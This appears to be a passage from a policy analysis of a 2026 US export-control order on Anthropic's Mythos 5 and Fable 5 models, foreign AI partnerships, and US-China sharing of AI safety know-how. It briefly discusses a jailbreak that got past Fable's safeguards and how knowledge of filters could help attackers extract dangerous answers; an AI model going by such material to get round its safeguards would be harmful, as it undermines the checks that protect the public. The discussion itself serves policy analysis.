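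Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly than access to Fable 5. Commerce no longer required a licence for Mythos 5 after 30 June, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before widening access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. In September, Anthropic let the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, test Mythos 5, more than three months after first offering access. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that only approved Glasswing partners received that model. By September, a foreign organisation that wanted a Mythos-class model no longer needed an export licence, but it still needed Anthropic's approval and probably Washington's agreement.

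### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter. American export controls usually work through published rules that specify, for all companies, which exports need a licence and to which destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, can also write privately to one company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. In April 2025 BIS used such a letter to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. National Law Review notes that the only public record of the letter was Nvidia's own financial filing, which reported a $5.5 billion charge.

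These letters are normally narrow, but the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, to require licences for dealings with specific Chinese parties that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or serve a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries, including China and Russia.

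The second provision fits the order badly. The Frankfurt bank has no obvious connection with Russian military intelligence. Commerce could answer that a Russian officer might use a stolen account or a front company in Germany, and such diversion is a real problem for any seller of sensitive goods. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on any item that a hostile state might obtain through a third country, which would make the regulation's list of countries pointless.

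Both provisions also depend on there being something to export. When the Frankfurt bank uses Fable 5, it sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but the weights stay where they are. The legal question is whether this means Anthropic has exported "the model", and lawyers have considered at least three things that might count as the export.

The weights are the simplest candidate, because anyone who holds them has the technology itself. A control on weights would apply to an employee who can read or copy the files, as the French researcher perhaps can, but not to the bank.

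The model's output is another candidate for the controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggests that working attack instructions from Fable 5 might therefore qualify. This theory is sensible for dangerous answers, but it doesn't cover harmless ones, such as a contract summary for the bank. To block those as well, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not mention individual outputs.

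The letter in effect restricted access to the running model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The argument therefore depends on whether access to the model counts as a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, layout or source code.

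BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software for years. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over a network is not an export if no software code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website after Lutnick sent his letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls the new controls unprecedented and cites the opinions in its full analysis, which Mondaq republished.

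Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, the training of an imitation on a model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets someone rebuild the model's abilities, then access gives away part of the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code with a lot of work, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. It would be strange to treat a chat with a model as a release because someone might copy the model through millions of chats.

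The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of items covered by the export rules. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Overall, the legal case for applying the order to Anthropic employees who handle the weights looks reasonable, but the case for applying it to customers like the bank looks weak.

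### The earlier rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried the simpler approach in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, best known for limiting chip exports, also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. By default, Commerce would refuse licences for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. It also covered closed weights that foreign developers trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips.

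Under that rule the Frankfurt bank could have used Fable 5 over the internet without an export licence. Anthropic would have needed to consider one only if it wanted to install the weights on the bank's own computers. It is sounder to control transfers of weights than online access, because a developer can close a foreign account but cannot recall weights after sending them.

Commerce never enforced its published rule controlling frontier model weights. In May 2025 the department issued a press release and told its staff not to enforce the rule. Lawyers often say the Trump administration rescinded it then, but the text stayed in the regulations. During the June dispute, Commerce used an unpublished letter to control access instead. Officials could in principle have revived the old rule, which would have covered the weights of several developers' models but would not have stopped an unknown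 person from using Fable through an account.

BIS formally rescinded the rule in a new regulation released on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new regulation requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre when the supplier knows that the centre will sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can therefore restrict remote use by controlling delivery of the chips, without having to argue that remote use is an export. This method would be hard to apply to models, because nothing is shipped when a foreign customer opens a Fable account. The rescission also removed the published control on model weights and did not replace it, so Commerce may have to send another letter if it wants to stop a developer from selling its weights abroad.

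### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction in June, though it is not publicly known to have received a letter. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the Mythos partners, it released GPT-5.6 to a small number of organisations. OpenAI said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor describes the partners as a short list that the government had approved. National Law Review reports that OpenAI accepted government approval rights over certain customers.

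OpenAI agreed to this, calling it a "short-term step" while officials worked out how to apply the June executive order on voluntary testing, but told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. It had a strong reason to cooperate because two weeks earlier its closest competitor had reportedly declined a request to pause and had lost its two best products the same day.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, openly linked the voluntary process to the export powers. In July a member of Congress asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies tempted to bypass the executive order's process now knew this (S&P Global, 2026). By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. A developer reading Kessler's answer would probably conclude that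 declining the voluntary review would risk a mandatory licence.

Some observers concluded that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. The government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 weakens that explanation, since officials also delayed a developer with which they were on good terms. But they asked OpenAI for a staged launch, whereas they recalled a product that Anthropic's customers were already using.

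### Was the order justified?

Officials had good reason to fear misuse of a model like Mythos 5. Reuters, which obtained the June letter, reported that Lutnick was worried about military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia (relayed in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

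Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's argument for stopping the transfer first and settling the technical dispute afterwards. Anthropic can switch a hosted model back on, but nobody can retrieve attack code that a foreign agency has saved. The argument is good when a pause does little harm, but this pause also took the models away from people who were using them to find and repair flaws. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

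Both sides agree that someone got past Fable's safeguards but disagree about what that person found. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later gave the one exploited flaw to eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

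If the results are right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from them, but Kessler offered little to counter them. He told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. No one had shown that a bypass that finds small flaws could also find serious ones, though Sacks's supporters could still argue that it might in future.

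The jailbreak also explains only the order's controls on Fable 5, not those on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 already had reduced safeguards, so the selected partners who used it did not need a jailbreak. The better reason to control Mythos 5 was the fear that a partner might pass access or results to China, but Commerce could have addressed that by naming the partners it distrusted.

How one judges the order depends partly on what should trigger a control. Tech Policy Press distinguishes an added-risk test, met when a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools do, from a capability test, met when a model has a sensitive ability. The Amazon finding meets the capability test but, on Anthropic's evidence, not the added-risk test. Nearly every frontier model would also meet the capability test, so a government that prefers it should be ready to control all of them. Commerce controlled only one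 company's models.

The lack of a published rule made this hard to challenge. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. Kessler later said that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did not need to. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public description of a jailbreak would help people use it, but the criteria for lifting an order can be published without revealing such details. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on every model that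 has them.

The order harmed customers who had no part in the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, and The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion had a contract licence from Anthropic to use Fable 5, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, but Anthropic could not serve it the model without an export licence. "Existential" seems to overstate the harm, since Legion could still use Claude Opus 4.8. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court with little to decide.

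The damage to trust could last longer. A bank that builds its fraud checks on an American model now knows that a government letter to the developer can stop those checks on a Friday evening. The order worked so quickly because Anthropic hosted the models, and a downloaded model can't be cut off this way. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and promised to publish its weights. Chinese models also carry security and legal risks. But with the weights, the Frankfurt bank could run Kimi K3 in its own data centre, where neither Moonshot nor Lutnick could turn it off.

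## National partnerships: what foreign governments give for access

A foreign government can offer an American developer more than a corporate customer can, including land, electricity, public contracts and, if it is rich, billions in investment. Since 2025 several governments have traded these for AI services, data centres or a closer relationship with the companies. Most of what they received stayed under American control, so the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was able to cut all of them off at once.

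### Capital and electricity from the Emirates

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, aiming for ten partnerships in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). The programme offers governments help building data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and a start-up fund that both sides pay into. In return, the partner country invests in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI began in the United States.

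The United Arab Emirates became the first partner later that month. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. The Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to EnterpriseAM. For every dollar the Emirates invest in the Abu Dhabi site, they will invest another in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Earlier in the year they had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and that pledge may have already included some of the matching money.

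OpenAI said it had agreed to nationwide ChatGPT access in the UAE, but not to free personal subscriptions, according to the Jerusalem Post's *UAE signs partnership with OpenAI for nationwide ChatGPT access*. Early reports had exaggerated what Emiratis would get. Axios wrote that the whole population would receive ChatGPT Plus, the paid version.

OpenAI has not said where it will store the weights. A cluster that answers ChatGPT requests needs the weights on its own machines, so there will probably be copies in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates would still have only hosted access, because American companies run the computers. In a statement on the programme's security, OpenAI promises that nobody will reach its models without its direct approval. It also says it will assess each new model's risks before deploying it, since some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain places. The Emirates could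 therefore pay for the building without OpenAI installing its best model there.

The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of these plans are legal duties. The clearest binding text is an American regulation on chips, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Since 10 July 2026, suppliers have been able to send advanced AI chips to Emirati government agencies and a list of approved companies without an export licence. OpenAI, Oracle and six other American companies are on the list. So are G42 and Core42, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. Unless they have become American companies by then, they will need the Commerce Department to approve a new application. The rule cites Emirati investment in the United States, military cooperation against Iran and the UAE's own export controls as reasons for the treatment.

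The rule covers chips but not access to models. An order like the one in June could still stop OpenAI from serving the Emirates, because American companies have to obey the US government wherever their servers are. A data centre in Abu Dhabi can therefore keep Emirati data in the country without guaranteeing access to ChatGPT.

The Emirates would keep the site, the power supply and perhaps the chips, and could use them to run another model. They already have a reasoning model, K2 Think, though its makers built it on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI would lose a very large data centre. Both American parties therefore have a reason to hesitate that they would not have with a country that only rents the service.

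### Britain's memoranda

Britain has offered much less money and received much vaguer promises. Its technology department, DSIT, signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and announced one with OpenAI in July.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says the two sides will explore how AI could improve online public services and will continue their joint research on risks through UK AISI. Anthropic would also share data on how people use its models, to help Britain plan for AI's effects on the economy. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions justice, defence and education as possible areas of use. It says OpenAI "may" explore joining AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres, and may set up a new programme to share technical information with UK AISI.

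Both memoranda end with a statement that they are voluntary and "not legally binding". They leave future purchasing decisions open and do not commit the companies to supply any particular model, give Britain priority or keep a service running. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI, ministers had no commitment in the memorandum to enforce.

After the memorandum, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, which will start by helping people find jobs and training. Britain could have bought such an assistant without a memorandum, but the agreement gave officials and engineers a reason to start talking and gave Anthropic a well-known public customer. Other governments seem to find this kind of document useful too. The Australian Government has a similar non-binding arrangement with Anthropic and says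 it is open to more.

The US government did not have to approve either memorandum, but the June order showed that a service provided under one could suddenly need an American licence. An agreement between the two governments might have dealt with that problem. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain provides for promoting both countries' AI exports and exchanging staff between CAISI and UK AISI, but its AI provisions do not guarantee access to any model.

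### American packages for export

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The US Commerce Department lists the packages it approves on a menu and promotes them to foreign governments and companies.

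An American company must lead each group, and Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The ownership rule is looser for open-weight models, as long as an American company adapts and supports them and they do not come from a "country of concern". In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's own country can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for sale in that country. A package for France could in principle include a model from Mistral, the leading French developer.

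Commerce had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November it chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Commerce also renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence", and opened a second route from 30 November for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the parts the buyer wants.

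Approval gives a group priority when it applies for an export licence, but does not guarantee the licence. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports both the announcement of the 33 groups and Commerce's new chip rule, which extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A package that one part of Commerce offers to Singapore could therefore include chips that need a licence from another part of the department.

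Sellers can ask for political risk insurance, which usually protects an investor against harmful acts by a foreign government. Commerce lists no similar protection for buyers against harmful acts by the US government, although after June some buyers would probably have wanted that more than any benefit on the list.

In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft and warn against simply approving deals that companies would make anyway. The programme's design gives this worry some support. Applicants need not name a buyer, and Commerce does not rank them against one another, so it has no direct way to tell which deals need its help. A small country's ministry might still benefit from a ready-made offer with access to American financing.

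| | Emirates and OpenAI | British memoranda | American export packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign state gives | Capital, a site, electricity | A public customer, testing expertise, possible sites | The purchase price |
| What is binding | The chip rule; the contract is secret | Nothing | Programme rules for sellers, and any sales contract |
| What is only intended | Opening dates, service to the wider region | New public services, more sharing of information | Government promotion and financing |
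| Where the weights sit | Probably Abu Dhabi, on machines that American companies operate | Not stated | Depends on the deal |
| What Washington must approve | Chips for unlisted companies; G42 and Core42 again in 2027 | Nothing for the memoranda themselves | The package, and any export licence it needs |

### Europe asks for Mythos

These arrangements mostly concerned ordinary AI services. In 2026 European governments also wanted Anthropic's Mythos for their cyber defences, because their banks and power companies run much the same software as American ones. Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was widening access to Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, presents the move as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department's order blocked every foreign user.

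G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week, and the order overshadowed their discussion of AI. French President Emmanuel Macron had already discussed options with Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Macron told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. Newsday (2026) also reports that he welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

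*At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) describes the main proposal, a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences. Europe would have given little in return. Macron suggested that security agencies cooperate first. Sources quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) spoke of partners who would "exchange innovations" to keep China from catching up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Americans would benefit too, because the two financial systems are connected. She had a point, since an attack on a European bank could spread losses to American ones. That gives Washington a reason to help, but it is not something Europe could threaten to withhold.

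Amodei partly supported the Europeans. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay together. He could promise them little, because his company's foreign employees could not legally use the model.

The summit ended without a scheme. The leaders asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The US Commerce Department lifted its controls two weeks later in return for Anthropic's promises to the American government. European pressure may have helped, but there is little public evidence that it did. The clearest European gain was ENISA's chance to test Mythos 5 in September.

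RUSI explains that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them for that purpose. EU leaders do not seem to have used this power in this bargaining. Unlike the American executive order, the Act sets out the power in public. However, it only lets officials examine a model, and does not let a power company use one to repair software. It would also probably be of little help with a model that its developer does not offer in Europe.

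### Macron's warning about the switch

At the working lunch in Evian, with Trump and the AI executives present, Macron warned that if Washington "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it, according to the National Law Review. He later told reporters that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

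The first half of the warning is right, and other leaders agreed with it. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Gartner, a technology research firm cited in the same article, said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The immediate damage was limited because Anthropic's older models kept running. An order covering every American model would be far worse for a country that used AI in its hospitals and tax offices.

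It is less certain that American companies would suffer enough for Washington to care. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in mid-2026. But developers who use such a service can change models easily and may care a lot about price, while a ministry that has trained thousands of staff on one system switches much more slowly. Macron's threat would therefore work over several years, as governments choose suppliers for new projects, and do little to prevent the next order.

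### What the alternatives protect against

Several governments have responded by paying for their own models. Macron promised more money for French AI, and the European Commission proposed laws to expand Europe's cloud, chip and AI industries. In Britain, a group that includes the weapons companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans to build what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". American officials cannot simply order a French company to stop running a French model in France.

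They can still affect what the company does next, because the chips are mostly American. The machines it already owns would keep working, but it would need new ones to train a better model. The other weakness is that Mistral's flagship model is strong but not at the frontier. American and Chinese organisations hold about nine-tenths of the computing capacity behind frontier models, according to the National Law Review. Mistral's model could summarise medical records or draft letters about tax, but a country that relied on it to find flaws in a power grid's software might miss some that an attacker with a Mythos-class model could find.

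Many national models are also less independent than they sound, because they are built on foreign ones. More than a third of the projects that start from an open model use an American one, and Singapore's SEA-LION now uses a Chinese base. The National Law Review argues that such models inherit the legal risks of the base model's country. This is true of licences and export rules, but nobody can switch off weights that a government has already downloaded, so building on a foreign base still removes the danger Macron described.

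A country can get the same protection faster and more cheaply by using an unmodified Chinese open-weight model. Leicht considers these models an attractive back-up for some purposes. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. A six-month delay would hardly matter for most office work, but it matters more in cyber defence, where attackers and defenders are racing to find the same flaws. RUSI thinks closed models are still ahead at the hardest part of exploiting those flaws.

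Open weights secure a country's access only to the version it already has. Z.ai could keep its next model private, or the Chinese government could tell it to, and the user would be left with a model that slowly falls behind. The user also has to run the model and watch for misuse without the developer's help. The model might contain hidden faults that its new owners do not know how to find. Companies with American business may also break American export rules by using a Chinese model in certain ways.

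Some customers may prefer to keep the American service and ask for a better contract. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. This protects customers from a supplier that would give in too easily. But the company would probably have to obey the order while the case went on, and in June Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with a government order. A contract could also promise compensation, but suppliers usually exclude losses caused by government orders, and compensation would not restore a hospital's software during the outage.

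The strongest contractual guarantee would be a copy of the weights held by a trustee in Europe, who could release it if the service stopped. This would protect Europe if either the company or the American government ended access. But the developer could no longer cut off a user who turned out to be dangerous, and neither Anthropic nor the American government is likely to accept that for a model like Mythos.

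Keeping more than one supplier is less ambitious and probably more useful. A government could design its services to move between an American model, a domestic one and an open one, and practise switching before it has to. The back-up would usually be worse than the main model, but it would keep a service such as the tax office running, even if more slowly. This doesn't help a cyber agency that wants the best model, because any alternative is by definition worse.

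### The supplier's case for keeping the switch

Developers' ability to cut off access is part of what makes it possible to share dangerous models, though European complaints tend to treat it as a defect. When Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview, it was "not confident that everybody should have access right now", as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports. The company could still share the model with selected partners because it could monitor them and close their accounts. If the outsiders who got in on the first day had taken a copy of the weights, they could have kept using the model after their accounts were closed.

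If European governments insisted on access that nobody could withdraw, Anthropic would probably refuse to share Mythos at all. Revocable access might then be the better deal for Europe too, because a bank that used Mythos for three months would keep all the repairs it made even after losing access.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic overstated the danger. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of Mythos's best-known discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But detecting a flaw that someone has already found is easier than searching a whole operating system for it. OpenAI shared more widely, giving thousands of vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws. Developers can therefore grant broad access and still be able to revoke it,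 at least for a somewhat weaker model.

The developer's argument also justifies only some uses of the switch. It supports closing the account of a bank whose employee is selling attack code, but not cutting off every foreign customer because of a jailbreak none of them had used. RUSI asks who decides which users get which level of access, on what published criteria, and how a user can appeal. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it cannot give a suspected attacker a week's notice, but it could suspend the account first and hear the appeal afterwards.

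A trusted-partner agreement could build on this distinction. Washington and the developers could still suspend a particular user of a dangerous model at once, but would have to give reasons and review the decision within days. For ordinary models, including those behind services like the GOV.UK assistant, Washington would promise governments enough notice to switch suppliers. A model like Fable 5 would be hard to classify because Anthropic sold it for everyday work, but it is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards.

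## Sharing safety know-how with a rival: nuclear weapon locks and the US-China talks

The Europeans who asked for Mythos got little of what they wanted, even though they were American allies, and Washington is not going to offer such a model to China. But an AI accident in one country can do damage in another, so each government has a reason to want the other's models to be safe. Either could help by sharing safety know-how without handing over a model, though it could not take that knowledge back. The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

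### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code, which the operators receive only in a crisis. It guards against thieves and against officers who go rogue or panic. It also protects foreigners, because a missile fired without permission would probably land abroad. But a commander without the code cannot fire quickly, which is a military disadvantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, includes the use of PALs among the decisions in which a state weighs military capability against shared safety.

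In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. This was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give this explanation in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), drawing on Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer*.

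In the 1990s, however, the United States reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with PALs. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that after September 2001 the United States considered offering PALs to Pakistan but decided that it legally could not. Instead, it paid for training and equipment to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Americans disable the weapon.

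Ding explains this largely by the complexity of the technology. American officials could convey the idea of an early lock in a speech. By the 1990s the locks were much more sophisticated and sat deep inside the warhead, so explaining them properly risked explaining the warhead too. Such help requires experts from both countries to work together for a long time, which governments allow only if they have some trust in each other.

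RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the PAL case that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Such contact between US and Chinese nuclear experts has declined. Their governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

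A permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, is unusually suitable for sharing because it does not make the weapon more powerful. Much of what makes an AI model safer also makes it more useful, so RAND thinks the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China and keep to subjects such as incident reporting.

### What each kind of know-how gives away

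Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. How serious these dangers are depends on the kind of know-how shared.

| Know-how | How it could make the rival more capable | What it could expose | Easier to share |
|---|---|---|---|
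| Incident reports | Hardly at all, if they omit how the model works | How capable a model is, and how it escaped control | A common definition of an incident |
| Test methods | Through tricks that bring out a model's best performance | Weak points in national networks, or weapons knowledge | Tests for false or biased answers; general testing software |
| Security practice | Hardly at all | The layout of one's own defences | Common standards and ways to check them |
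| Safeguards | By making a powerful model safe enough to release | How to get past one's own filters | Ways to test monitoring systems |
| Alignment training | Directly, since it often improves the model | Unpublished training methods | Research that is already public |

Sharing test methods can help a rival make its models more capable, even though a test measures a model without changing it. A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do has to get its best performance out of it. One early technique was to tell a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival who learned a better technique of this kind from an American test could do the same. And if there were a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, someone trying to build such a model could also use it to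 measure their progress.

American officials could in principle get round this by giving a Chinese developer a list of indicators similar to the NNSA's list for Anthropic, which left out the weapons physics. This would achieve little for nuclear weapons, because China's weapons scientists can write their own list. It might be more useful for biological weapons, but the list would show China which questions American experts consider most telling.

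If American experts taught a Chinese laboratory to guard its model weights better, the weights would be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal, but also for American intelligence agencies. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own security arrangements secret, as countries have done with encryption standards. Better security would achieve less in China's case because several of its leading developers publish their weights.

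AI safeguards are more sensitive to share than nuclear weapon locks because their details help an attacker, as Anthropic's classifier scores helped the government's testers. A Chinese agency that learned how an American filter worked could use that knowledge to protect Chinese models or to get dangerous answers out of American ones, and the US government could not tell which it was doing. Sharing methods for testing whether a monitoring system works is safer, since each side can apply them to its own system in private.

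Alignment training, which tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, is the hardest kind of safety know-how to separate from capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This makes the model less likely to insult users or explain how to make poison, but also much better at following instructions. A government that gave a rival an improved version of this method would also be helping it build a better product. But poor alignment might cause a capable model to act against everyone's wishes, so governments may be least willing to share the know-how that would help most.

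Bucknall and colleagues are most optimistic about codifying practices that both sides already know and about verification, meaning technical ways to check a claim about an AI system. For example, a government could confirm how much computing power a rival used to train a model without learning how the model works. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector counting chips in a data centre also sees its security systems, and a country that helps design the checking device might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

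Much know-how crosses the border without a treaty. Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017. The United States can also benefit from work done in China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory there published "deep residual nets", a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. A government that withholds a safety method therefore has to consider how long its rival would take to discover it or read about it.

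### Why safer technology can lead to more risk

Sharing know-how that contains no capability at all, like the PAL, could still reduce risk less than hoped, because a rival that feels safer may take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, though usually not fast enough to cancel the whole benefit. Competitors in a race have an additional reason to respond to better safety by going faster.

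*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a simple model in which two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. If a state wins, *s* is its chance of using the technology without a disaster that harms both states. More safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*.

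Decisiveness, *m*, measures how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. Enmity, *η*, measures how much a state minds losing. A state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − *η*, and a disaster at 0.

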